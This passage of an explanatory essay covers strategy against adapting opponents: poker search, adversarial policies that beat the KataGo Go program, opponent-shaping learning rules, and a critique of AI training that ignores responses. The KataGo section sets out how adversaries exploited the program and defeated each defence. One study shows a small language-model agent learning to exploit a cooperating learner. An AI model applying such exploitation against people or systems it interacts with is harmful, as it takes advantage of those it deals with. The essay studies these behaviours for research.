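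Brown and colleagues prove that with enough continuation strategies, any solution of the shortened game is part of a Nash equilibrium of the full game. In poker, fewer than ten may be enough for strong play. One reason is that the opponent chooses a strategy separately in each situation it can distinguish, so ten strategies across 100 situations give it 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

### Results at the poker table

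The researchers used this method to build Modicum, a program that plays heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em. In this two-player form of poker, players can bet as much as they have. They tested it against Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which won the annual computer poker competitions of 2016 and 2018. The table gives Modicum's average winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet), with 95 per cent margins of error:

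| How the program plans | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values per position | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Modicum narrowly beat both programs. Most of the improvement over the blueprint came simply from adding search. Giving the opponent a choice added 16 points against Baby Tartanian8, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It also added 12 points against Slumbot, though that gain could be due to chance.

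A test in a smaller poker game gives better evidence that the opponent needs a choice. The program had prepared for bets of half the pot and the whole pot, but its opponent bet three quarters of the pot. When the program worked out its reply using one value per position, a perfect opponent could exploit it more than if it had treated the bet as one of the two it had prepared for. With 16 values per position, it did almost as well as if it had prepared for the three-quarter bet from the start.

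The savings in computing were much larger than the winning margins. Modicum's strategy took 700 core hours (one core hour is an hour's work by one processor core) and 16 gigabytes of memory. Slumbot's took about 250,000 core hours and 2 terabytes, and Baby Tartanian8's about 2 million core hours and 18 terabytes. Modicum could play an entire hand in about 20 seconds on a four-core processor like those in laptops. Brown and colleagues thought it was probably weaker than Libratus, the program that had defeated top professionals in 2017.

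Kroer and Sandholm say that the same approach was the key technique in Pluribus, the first program to outplay the best humans at no-limit hold'em with more than two players. In Pluribus, every player can choose among continuation strategies. The proof that the method leads to an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, so the evidence that it works in Pluribus comes from the program's results.

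### Beating a weak player without becoming one

A strategy's exploitability is how much more a perfect opponent can win against it than they would in equilibrium. In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, exploitability is 1 for always playing Rock, 2 for always playing Paper, and 0 for the equilibrium strategy. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of ⅓, because an opponent can profit by always playing Rock.

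An unexploitable strategy can also win very little. The 40/40/20 strategy earns nothing even against an opponent who always plays Rock. Always answering with Paper would earn one point a round, but an opponent who was only pretending to be predictable could switch to Scissors and win two. A program that tries to exploit a flawed opponent therefore needs to limit what it can lose if its model of the opponent is wrong.

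The standard way to make this trade-off is called a restricted Nash response. The program assumes that with probability w the opponent follows the model, and that otherwise it is fully rational and knows what the program is trying to do. If the model says that the opponent always plays Rock, the options include these:

| Plan (Rock/Paper/Scissors, per cent) | Gain if the opponent always plays Rock | Exploitability |
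|---|---|---|
| 40/40/20 | 0 | 0 |
| 32/52/16 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 40/60/0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0/100/0 | 1 | 2 |

The second plan compromises by following the equilibrium four times out of five and playing Paper the fifth time. The third plan gains three times as much at the same risk. It never plays Scissors, which loses to Rock, but it plays Rock often enough to discourage the opponent from switching to Scissors. It is the restricted Nash response for any w between 0.4 and 0.8. Below that range the program should follow the equilibrium, and above it the program should always play Paper.

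Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, combined this idea with depth-limited search. They prove that, apart from errors in the values and calculations,

exploitability ≤ gain × w / (1 − w)

At w = 0.5, the program risks no more than it gains if the model is right. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game used in research, its exploitability at that setting rarely reached a tenth of its gain. The exception was against nearly perfect opponents when the program's values were approximate. The program could gain little from these opponents, and its exploitability could exceed that gain.

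They also tested a version without this protection against a more recent Slumbot, whose strategy they had been given. It won 1.774 big blinds per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose about 0.75, so even a competition winner can have serious weaknesses. But this version assumes its model of the opponent is exact, and could lose heavily to an opponent that doesn't match it.

This older method can also misjudge an opponent, because it assumes perfect play beyond the depth limit. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Battleships on a board of four squares. Each player hides a one-square ship, and the two then take turns shooting. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so a player who hides the ship there and shoots first is certain to win. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. When the method looked one or two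 opponent moves ahead, it missed the winning square and averaged 0.25, the same as against a perfect opponent. It found the square only when it looked three opponent moves ahead.

The newer method builds on Brown and colleagues' continuation strategies. In the part of the calculation where the opponent follows the model, the model also determines the opponent's play beyond the depth limit. In the other part, a rational opponent can still choose among several strategies. With this change, the program scored 1 in the Battleships game at every depth.

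In Leduc hold'em, the new method, also with no protection, won 2.3 times as much as the old one against an opponent that only checked or folded in the first round and only bet or called in the second. Against three other artificial opponents with similar habits, the ratio ranged from 1 to 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, however, the new method won only about 2.5 per cent more. The large improvements seem to require an opponent whose mistakes come late in the game. The method also failed to find an unexploitable strategy in Leduc, because the researchers gave it only two continuation strategies of its own.

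### Go programs and an opponent unlike themselves

Both players in Go see the whole board, so a single value for each position is enough to choose a move, provided the value is correct. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns these values by playing against itself. It then chooses moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the more promising lines of play. The amount of search before each move is measured in "visits". KataGo's own neural network supplies the opponent's moves in both training and search, so its play is suited to an opponent who plays as it does.

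Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used its network to predict its replies when looking ahead. Such an adversary searches for a best response to one fixed opponent, and its success sets a lower bound on how exploitable that opponent is.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo used no search. After the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, it lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and captured the whole ring. The table gives its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the passing rule:

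| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but it isn't a practical defence. The researchers estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than any human player at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before it lost the ring.

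The adversary loses to amateur Go players. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

A likely explanation is that KataGo seldom creates these positions when it plays itself, so it gets little practice in judging them. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge on an unexploitable equilibrium, but KataGo's training evidently had not. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also consider self-play a likely cause. They trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of the type of neural network most Go programs use. It had the same weakness, so they ruled out the usual network type as the cause.

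### Defences that stop only the last attack

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits. Lenders face the same difficulty when they refit their scoring rules, because applicants can adapt to the new rules.

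Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other was the vision transformer. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each defence, all at 65,536 visits:

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, network of December 2023 | 27% |
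| Ring positions in training, network of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each comes from a different adversary and the vision transformer was already a weaker player. The May 2024 network had trained more on ring positions than the December one, yet it lost more often because the researchers had found a better attack. They also found a new attack that doesn't involve rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91 per cent of games against the December network, though at only 512 visits.

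Some defences did make attacks harder. A fresh adversary trained against the final network from the nine rounds won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any particular attack, but that none of the defences stops an attacker who can train against the defended program. Such an attacker has the follower's advantage of seeing a finished strategy before choosing its own. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety of opponents, or updating the program while attackers are still learning to beat it. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how easily an adversary could beat current versions.

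In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied the program for months, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting. Nothing in that account suggests that he used a ring attack. Even with the handicap, he didn't claim that he could beat KataGo consistently, and he had said before the match that humans can't beat AI in an even game.

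Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it was "too perfect", because it didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. A program that expects its opponent to play as well as it does has little reason to set traps, although a player who starts 18 points behind may need the opponent to make mistakes. Even so, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that the program's second move in the first game was so unusual that it made Shin's preparation useless. Shin judged that the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but KataGo won the game.

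## Learning agents that take account of each other's learning

The programs that learned to beat KataGo trained against a copy of it that was no longer learning, so the weaknesses they found remained. If KataGo had been learning too, each side would have been training against an opponent that kept changing. This happens whenever several programs learn while interacting with each other, for example when competing shops all use software that sets prices by trial and error.

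### Two learners that end up defecting

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to high rewards. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and it learns by making small changes to the numbers, or parameters, that define the policy. The standard methods treat everything outside the agent as a fixed environment, in which the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of success. This assumption fails when another agent is also learning, because that agent's policy affects the results and keeps changing. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. Like Lucas's economists, the agent has data about how others behaved under conditions that no longer hold.

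Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied a Prisoner's Dilemma with these rewards, agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the agents cooperate with probabilities x and y, agent 1's average reward is

V₁ = −2 − x + 2y

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. Both agents start by cooperating with probability ½, which gives each an average payoff of −1.5. If only agent 1 were learning, it would stop cooperating and get −1. But agent 2 also learns to stop cooperating, so both end up with −2.

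Repeating the game makes a better result possible, because an agent can reward or punish the other's last move. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, and two agents that play it earn −1 each. Foerster and colleagues let their agents learn such strategies by giving each policy five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents that learned independently still defected almost all the time.

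In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Independent learners didn't settle at this equilibrium. Whenever one chose heads more often, the other learned to exploit it, and the first then had to change.

### Including the opponent's next step

Foerster and colleagues proposed a learning rule called LOLA, after the initials of their title. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) agent 1's expected total reward. An independent, or naive, learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁ while θ₂ stays where it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

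V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step a naive opponent would take next:

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The number η sets how far the opponent moves at each step. If the step is small,

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The next move is to differentiate this with respect to θ₁. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that Δθ₂ is itself a function of θ₁, because what the opponent learns depends on how agent 1 plays. The slope that the LOLA agent follows is therefore

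∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

Foerster and colleagues leave out one further term, which comes from the effect of θ₁ on ∂V₁/∂θ₂. The remaining expression has the same form as the opening section's formula, with a direct effect and an effect through the responder's reaction. Here the reaction is a change in what the opponent learns. Researchers use the term "opponent shaping" for deliberately influencing what an opponent learns.

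In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shaping works only if agent 1's policy reacts to what the opponent does. If both agents have a fixed probability of cooperating, agent 2 loses 1 by cooperating whatever agent 1 does, so the second derivative is zero and LOLA changes nothing. Suppose instead that agent 1 cooperates with probability a after the opponent has cooperated and b after it has defected, while the opponent always cooperates with probability y. Over many rounds their average rewards are

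V₁ = −2 − b + (2 − a + b)y

V₂ = −2 + 2b + (2a − 2b − 1)y

Suppose a, b and y all start at ½. If agent 1 is naive, the slope is −½ for both a and b, so it learns to cooperate less whatever the opponent did. With η = ½, LOLA adds 2 to the slope for a and subtracts 2 from the slope for b, making them +1.5 and −2.5. Agent 1 therefore moves towards tit-for-tat. Once a exceeds b by more than ½, the opponent earns more by cooperating and learns to do so. Agent 1 has no built-in preference for fairness, and reciprocates only because this teaches the opponent to cooperate.

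The full experiments gave the same result. The table compares pairs of identical learners after 50 training runs, with exact calculation of the slopes:

| | Two naive learners | Two LOLA learners |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, average reward | −1.98 | −1.06 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat measure | 20.8% | 81.0% |
| Matching pennies, equilibrium measure | 0% | 98.8% |
| Matching pennies, standard deviation of reward | 0.37 | 0.02 |

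The tit-for-tat measure can't be the share of runs that ended in cooperation, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, their average reward would have been about −1.8. The rewards are clearer evidence. LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17 when the agents had to estimate the slopes from sampled games.

A different test paired unlike learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Second-order LOLA assumes that the opponent uses ordinary LOLA. These are each learner's average rewards:

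| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA earns a higher return, whether its opponent is a naive learner or another LOLA agent. Reasoning one step further than LOLA lowers its return, most of all against a naive learner, because it overestimates how sophisticated that opponent is. Some of the people in Goodie, Doshi and Young's experiment overestimated short-sighted opponents in the same way. However, Foerster and colleagues tested only gradient-based learners, which change their strategies in small steps, and they expected that an adversary using a broader search might find ways to exploit LOLA.

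### A leader that mistakes another leader for a follower

The coffee market from the opening section shows what LOLA gets wrong. Suppose the two firms learn their prices step by step, with η = ¼, so that one step takes a naive firm exactly to its best response. Two naive firms then reach the Nash equilibrium, but LOLA leads elsewhere:

| | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 33.3 and 33.3 | 2,222 and 2,222 |
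| LOLA learner against naive learner | 35.7 and 33.9 | 2,232 and 2,302 |
| Two LOLA learners | 36.4 and 36.4 | 2,314 and 2,314 |

Against a naive rival, the LOLA firm finds the price a Stackelberg leader would choose. It raises its price because the rival learns to charge more in response, though the rival gains more from the higher prices than the LOLA firm does.

When both firms use LOLA, each keeps wrongly predicting that the other is about to cut its price by 2.3. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA inconsistent because its model of the opponent is correct only if the opponent is a naive learner. The paper also calls LOLA agents "arrogant" because they expect to shape the opponent without having to adapt to its shaping of them. LOLA agents can also leave an equilibrium even though neither could gain by moving alone. In this market, leaving it earns both firms more money at the expense of coffee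 buyers, but it may turn out badly in other games.

LOLA also requires the opponent's rewards, parameters and learning rule, all of which appear in its formula. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the parameters from the opponent's behaviour in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but an agent loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and agents that had to estimate them did so about 60 per cent of the time.

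Some later methods keep LOLA's approach but fix parts of it. COLA is designed to make the two agents' predictions consistent. *LOQA* (2024) describes Stable Opponent Shaping as a blend of LOLA and a more stable method with stronger convergence guarantees.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) drops the derivatives. It plays a larger game in which each move is a choice of policy for a whole episode of the original game. The other agents then update their policies and the next episode begins. The M-FOS agent can learn to influence the others without a formula for how they learn, by trying different policies and observing how the others behave many updates later. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports that M-FOS beat LOLA agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but that its two-level design is hard to scale up.

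Advantage Alignment is simpler to compute. An action's advantage is how much better it does for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. For two agents, the rule given by Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ at time t with

A₁(t) + βγ · S₁(t) · A₂(t)

where S₁(t) adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, giving less weight to older ones, and β and γ are constants. Suppose β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, and an action would cost agent 1 0.4 but gain agent 2 3. If agent 1's only earlier advantage was +2, in the previous round, S₁ is 1.8 and the action scores +0.57, so agent 1 learns to repeat it. If that earlier advantage was −2, the action scores −1.37. An agent for which things have gone well thus learns to benefit the other, and one for which they have gone badly learns to harm it.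 This resembles tit-for-tat, although the agent never has to predict a learning step.

### Language models that exploit a learner

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models can shape each other. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, which made each move by producing a single token, such as C to cooperate or D to defect. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

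Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner saw the last round's moves and updated its parameters after every episode to increase its reward. The shaper also saw a running count of the outcomes so far in the trial. It updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total reward over all five episodes, so it could benefit from what its opponent learned during the trial.

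The table gives average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting nearly all the time against an opponent that nearly always cooperated. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The opponent could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. It may have failed to discover this because an agent that has almost stopped defecting collects little evidence of what defection would earn, as in a self-confirming equilibrium. The researchers measured these scores after training,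 so the scores don't show how long an opponent that went on learning would have kept cooperating.

In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both go for the stag, but a hunter who goes for it alone gets nothing, and hunting hares is safer. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled for hares. When one agent was a shaper, both hunted the stag. In an altered Prisoner's Dilemma, where the shaper alone received 6 for mutual cooperation, every pair cooperated. The shaper exploited its opponent or cooperated with it depending on which brought the shaper a higher reward.

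To check whether the shaper's extra information explained its success, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode. Both still defected and earned 1. But this test gave both agents the same learning rate, while the shaper in the main Prisoner's Dilemma experiment had a learning rate one tenth of its opponent's. A player that changes slowly resembles a leader that has committed to a strategy, so some of the shaper's advantage may have come from learning more slowly. The results also come from one small model in games with two moves and no communication between agents. They are evidence that a model trained on its own interactions can be exploited, but a model whose parameters stay fixed during use isn't learning in this sense.

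### Shaping in a simulated climate market

Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation in which five companies and three investors face a century of climate risk. Each year the companies decide how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change, and the investors decide which companies to fund. This looks like a social dilemma because each company pays for its own efforts while all of them share the benefit.

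The original simulation didn't behave like a social dilemma. Agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached about the same results even with huge rewards for backing green companies. The researchers proved, for a simplified version, that a dilemma exists only when spending is effective enough to benefit the group but not the company that pays. They multiplied the effectiveness of spending by 70 to get clear differences in the full version. The original figures implied that keeping warming to 1.5°C would take $2.3 trillion a year. By the simulation's formula, the altered version needs only about $33 billion for the same effect on risk.

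In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO and reduced climate risk to the lowest level the simulation allows, even though its companies spent less on the climate than any of the PPO companies. They spent when risk was rising, while the PPO companies spent erratically. The gain therefore seems to have come largely from better timing and coordination, since the PPO companies should have spent too little if they had merely been tempted to let others pay.

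Two features of the experiment weaken it as a guide to policy. First, all the companies trained with Advantage Alignment shared one set of parameters, although real companies are not copies of one another. The PPO companies did not share parameters, because sharing made PPO perform worse. Second, Duque and colleagues explain that early in training, agents' estimates of their own rewards lag behind their improving results, so S₁ tends to be positive and the rule favours actions that help others. Some of the cooperation is therefore a by-product of estimation error, and it is unclear how much came from agents influencing one another's learning. Still, the study shows that the method can run in a simulation far more complicated than a repeated matrix game.

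### The claim that AI training ignores responses

Most AI systems don't learn by any of these methods. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that mainstream training treats the world as if it doesn't respond to the system. Developers train language models on a fixed collection of text, improve them against a frozen model of what people prefer, and test them on fixed sets of questions. The paper calls this approach solipsistic and argues that even an extremely capable system built this way would be unlikely to cooperate well, because its designers would have prepared it for a world that its actions don't affect.

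They define two terms. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. A problem has endogenous non-stationarity if putting a policy π to use changes these probabilities, or the rewards, because other agents adapt to it:

P_π(s′ | s, a) ≠ P(s′ | s, a)

A change of season would not count, since it would have happened anyway. The train-test-deploy gap is the resulting difference in performance:

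Gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_deploy(π)

J_train, a fixed-behaviour forecast, is the expected reward if everyone behaves as in the historical data, and J_deploy is the expected reward once they have adapted. This distinction extends the idea behind performative prediction from single predictions to sequences of decisions among several agents.

Trivedi and colleagues go further and argue that optimizing against a fixed world undermines itself. They call a policy self-undermining if the small change that most improves J_train makes J_deploy worse. Exploiting a pattern aggressively gives others a reason to change the behaviour that produced it, and the researchers expect more capable systems to provoke stronger reactions.

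### What they prove and what they illustrate

The proof that self-undermining can occur uses the chain rule to split the change in J_deploy into a direct effect and an effect through the others' responses, as in the opening section's formula. It then assumes that the others' adaptations harm the deployer. If the responses are large enough, this harm outweighs the direct gain.

In the coffee market, for example, if firm 1 charges 35 and its rival charges the best response of 33.75, a forecast that holds the rival's behaviour fixed implies that firm 1 should cut its price. Firm 1 should actually raise its price, because the rival will respond to the change.

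The argument fails in the opening section's output market. If firm 1 produces 30 units and firm 2 answers with 45, firm 1's direct gain from producing slightly more is 15 per unit. Firm 2's output harms firm 1, as the formal condition requires. But firm 2 responds by producing less, which adds another 15 to the gain, and a stronger response would add more. Trivedi and colleagues require the response to be large without specifying its direction. Their wording, that adaptations "harm" the deployer, would exclude this market, but using it as a condition would mean assuming much of what the proof is meant to establish. The result therefore shows how responses can defeat an optimizer under certain conditions, but not how often they do. The claim that the problem grows with capability is unproven.

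Most of the other support comes from examples. People who rely on satellite navigation form weaker mental maps, insurers that monitor driving change how people drive, and websites adapt to each new ranking rule of a search engine. These examples are good evidence that people and organisations respond to automated systems, but weaker evidence of a performance gap. The researchers don't compare J_train with J_deploy in any of them, and users' weaker mental maps don't make a navigation program's directions worse.

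In some of the examples, the deployer even benefits when other agents adapt. Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. The sellers gained from one another's adaptation at their customers' expense. This is a serious problem, but it differs from self-undermining, in which the optimizer itself does worse. It fits better with the researchers' other concern, that a powerful new system could move a whole society from a good equilibrium to a bad one that is hard to leave.

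Failures among several optimizing agents also take forms that have little to do with responses:

| Kind of failure | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Separate actions add up to a change that at least one agent didn't foresee | Fleets in different regions together destroy a fish stock |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Scientists spend research time competing for grants |
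| Adversarial optimization | An opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model | A trader moves a price to trick others into buying |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | A seller posts fake reviews |
| Goal co-option | An opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on | An intruder alters an agent's software |

The fishing fleets can destroy the stock even if none of them reacts to the others, though each still needs to know how much the others are catching. Responses are central to another case of accidental steering, in which two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an ordinary biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars. If one program always charges 1 per cent less than its rival, and the rival always charges 27 per cent more than the first, prices rise by about 26 per cent a round, and a $50 book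 passes $20 million after 57 rounds. Neither program was powerful or exploited anyone, and a price cap would have prevented the problem.

### What a defender of ordinary training could answer

Trivedi and colleagues reject the argument that responses are just one more thing for better models to predict. They say that a new system creates situations with no precedent, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that there are too many agents to model. These difficulties are real, but prediction is still possible. A forecaster can look for a forecast that stays correct after people have reacted to it, as in an equilibrium model. The lending rule in Nairobi that allowed for people's responses did better than the standard one when both were public, even though its model of those responses was imperfect. Trivedi and colleagues also object that any model of agents who model each other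 has to stop somewhere, and so treats something as fixed. But stopping early may do little harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA did better than the version that looked one step further.

Developers also update their systems as the world changes, releasing new versions trained on newer data. Some have trained systems against opponents that improve, as in self-play, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) credits with AlphaGo Zero's discoveries in Go. Trivedi and colleagues accept that such methods exist but say they are still marginal in how developers build the leading models. This defence is only partly convincing, because a lender that keeps refitting its rule can get stuck at a bad one, and KataGo's training against itself left it vulnerable to an unfamiliar opponent.

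The researchers' separate objection is that even if a system could foresee every response, people should still be able to contest decisions that affect them and to disagree about what the system ought to aim for. This argument about legitimate authority may be right, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces systems that perform badly.

The hardest question for the position paper is whether its remedy would bring cooperation. The language-model shaper took account of its opponent's learning and used it to take almost everything. Trivedi and colleagues don't claim that awareness of others is enough. They also want institutions that make cooperation worthwhile, such as reputation systems and enforceable rules. Someone who defends building AI in the ordinary way could accept this and leave law and regulation to supply the institutions. The researchers answer that a capable system may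 find gaps in the rules faster than regulators can close them, and that cars became safer through changes in design as well as liability after accidents.

Their most practical proposal is to test systems against people or programs that adapt to them, and to score the result after that adaptation. Such tests could measure the gap that the examples do not. The testers would have to choose how the other agents learn, how far ahead they reason and when to score the result. As Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, the result would be informative only if those agents responded roughly as real people, organisations and programs would.

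## What the cases share and where they differ

The planners in the seven cases faced very different responders. In the table, a response offsets an action if the planner ends up with less than the fixed-behaviour forecast, and reinforces it if the planner ends up with more.

| Case | Who responds | What they observe | How soon they can change | Whether they look ahead | Effect on the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
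| Price cuts | Rival firms | Prices and their own sales | Days or weeks | Seldom far | Offsets |
| Tariffs | Foreign governments | Announced rates | Days to months | Yes, often to the next round | Offsets if they retaliate, reinforces if they make concessions |
| Airport security | Attackers | Screening, and patrol patterns over time | Weeks or months | Some plan well in advance | Offsets if they switch targets, reinforces if they give up |
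| Inflation policy | Firms and workers | Past inflation and announcements | When they next agree on wages or prices | Disputed | Offsets surprise inflation, reinforces a believed promise |
| Credit scoring | Loan applicants | Decisions, or the rule itself if published | Days to months | Little, since they adapt to the current rule | Offsets if they fake, reinforces if they become better borrowers |
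| Game-playing programs | The opponent | The whole board in chess and Go, but not the other hand in poker | The next move | Often many moves | Offsets |
| Learning agents | Other learners | Results of earlier rounds | A small step at each update | Standard learners don't | Offsets or reinforces, depending on what they learn |

A response matters only if the responder notices the action or its effects, has a reason to change, can change in time, and affects the planner's result by changing. A fixed-behaviour forecast drops the term (∂u/∂b) · r′(a) from the opening section's formula, and that term is zero unless all four conditions hold. If the responder doesn't notice, has no reason to change or can't change in time, r′(a) is zero. If its behaviour doesn't affect the planner's result, ∂u/∂b is zero.

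An action can hurt another agent without giving it a reason to change its behavior. In the tariff example, Home's tax on steel hurt its partner but didn't change the partner's best tariff.

Whether a response comes in time depends on how long the planner's action lasts. Suppose that the coffee seller's price cut runs for ten weeks and that the profits given earlier are weekly. The seller gains 312.5 a week until its rival replies and loses about 273 a week afterwards. If the rival takes five weeks to reply, the seller ends up about 195 ahead. If the rival takes four weeks, the seller ends up about 391 behind.

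### Moves that nobody sees

A forecast that assumes the others won't change their behaviour is exactly right if they can't detect the move until the planner has its result. But they may detect a hidden move through its effects. If a coffee seller offered unadvertised discounts, its rival would still notice losing a quarter of its sales.

People can also predict a move they can't see. In Barro and Gordon's model, this year's inflation can't change expectations that people have already formed, but they still know whether the policymaker follows a rule or chooses year by year. Likewise, attackers who can't see where an airport guard is today may know how often guards cover each target.

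### Small firms in large markets

A price-taker is a firm that treats the market price as given. Suppose 1,000 farms grow wheat, the price is 120 minus a thousandth of total output, and growing q units costs a farm ½q². A price-taking farm expands until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for, which happens when q equals the price. Each farm grows 60 units, sells them at 60 each and makes a profit of 1,800.

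If one farm grows 59 units instead, the price rises by 0.001 as long as nobody responds. The other 999 farms each grow very slightly more, and together they replace about half of the missing unit. This response is large compared with the action, but the first farm can ignore it because it lowers the price by only 0.0005, which costs the farm about 0.03 out of revenue of 3,540.

Ignoring its own effect on the price costs the farm even less. If it allowed for that effect, it would grow 59.94 units and earn less than 0.002 more. In a market 500 times smaller with only two farms, a farm that allowed for its effect would grow 45 units and earn 225 more.

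A forecast that assumes a fixed price fails if all farms change their output at once. If the government pays one farm a subsidy of 10 a unit, that farm grows 70 units and the price stays at about 60. If it pays every farm the subsidy, each grows 65 and the price falls to 55. The agriculture ministry therefore has to account for the change in price when it forecasts the effect of a subsidy to every farm, although a single farmer can safely ignore the effect of his own output on the price.

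*Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008) extended this reasoning to industries whose firms grow, shrink, enter and leave. Each firm in the model has a quality level and can pay to improve it, with uncertain results. The usual solution is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's best response depends on its own level and the number of competitors at each level. For an industry of 20 firms and 40 levels, storing one such strategy would take more than 20 million gigabytes of memory.

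In an oblivious equilibrium, each firm considers only its own level and assumes that the rest of the industry stays at its long-run average. Its strategy must be the best one under that assumption, and the firms' strategies together must produce that average. With many firms, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so the industry as a whole changes little.

Weintraub and colleagues measure the error by what a firm could gain by paying attention. If x is the firm's quality level and s the current state of its competitors, the error is

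E[V*(x, s) − V(x, s)]

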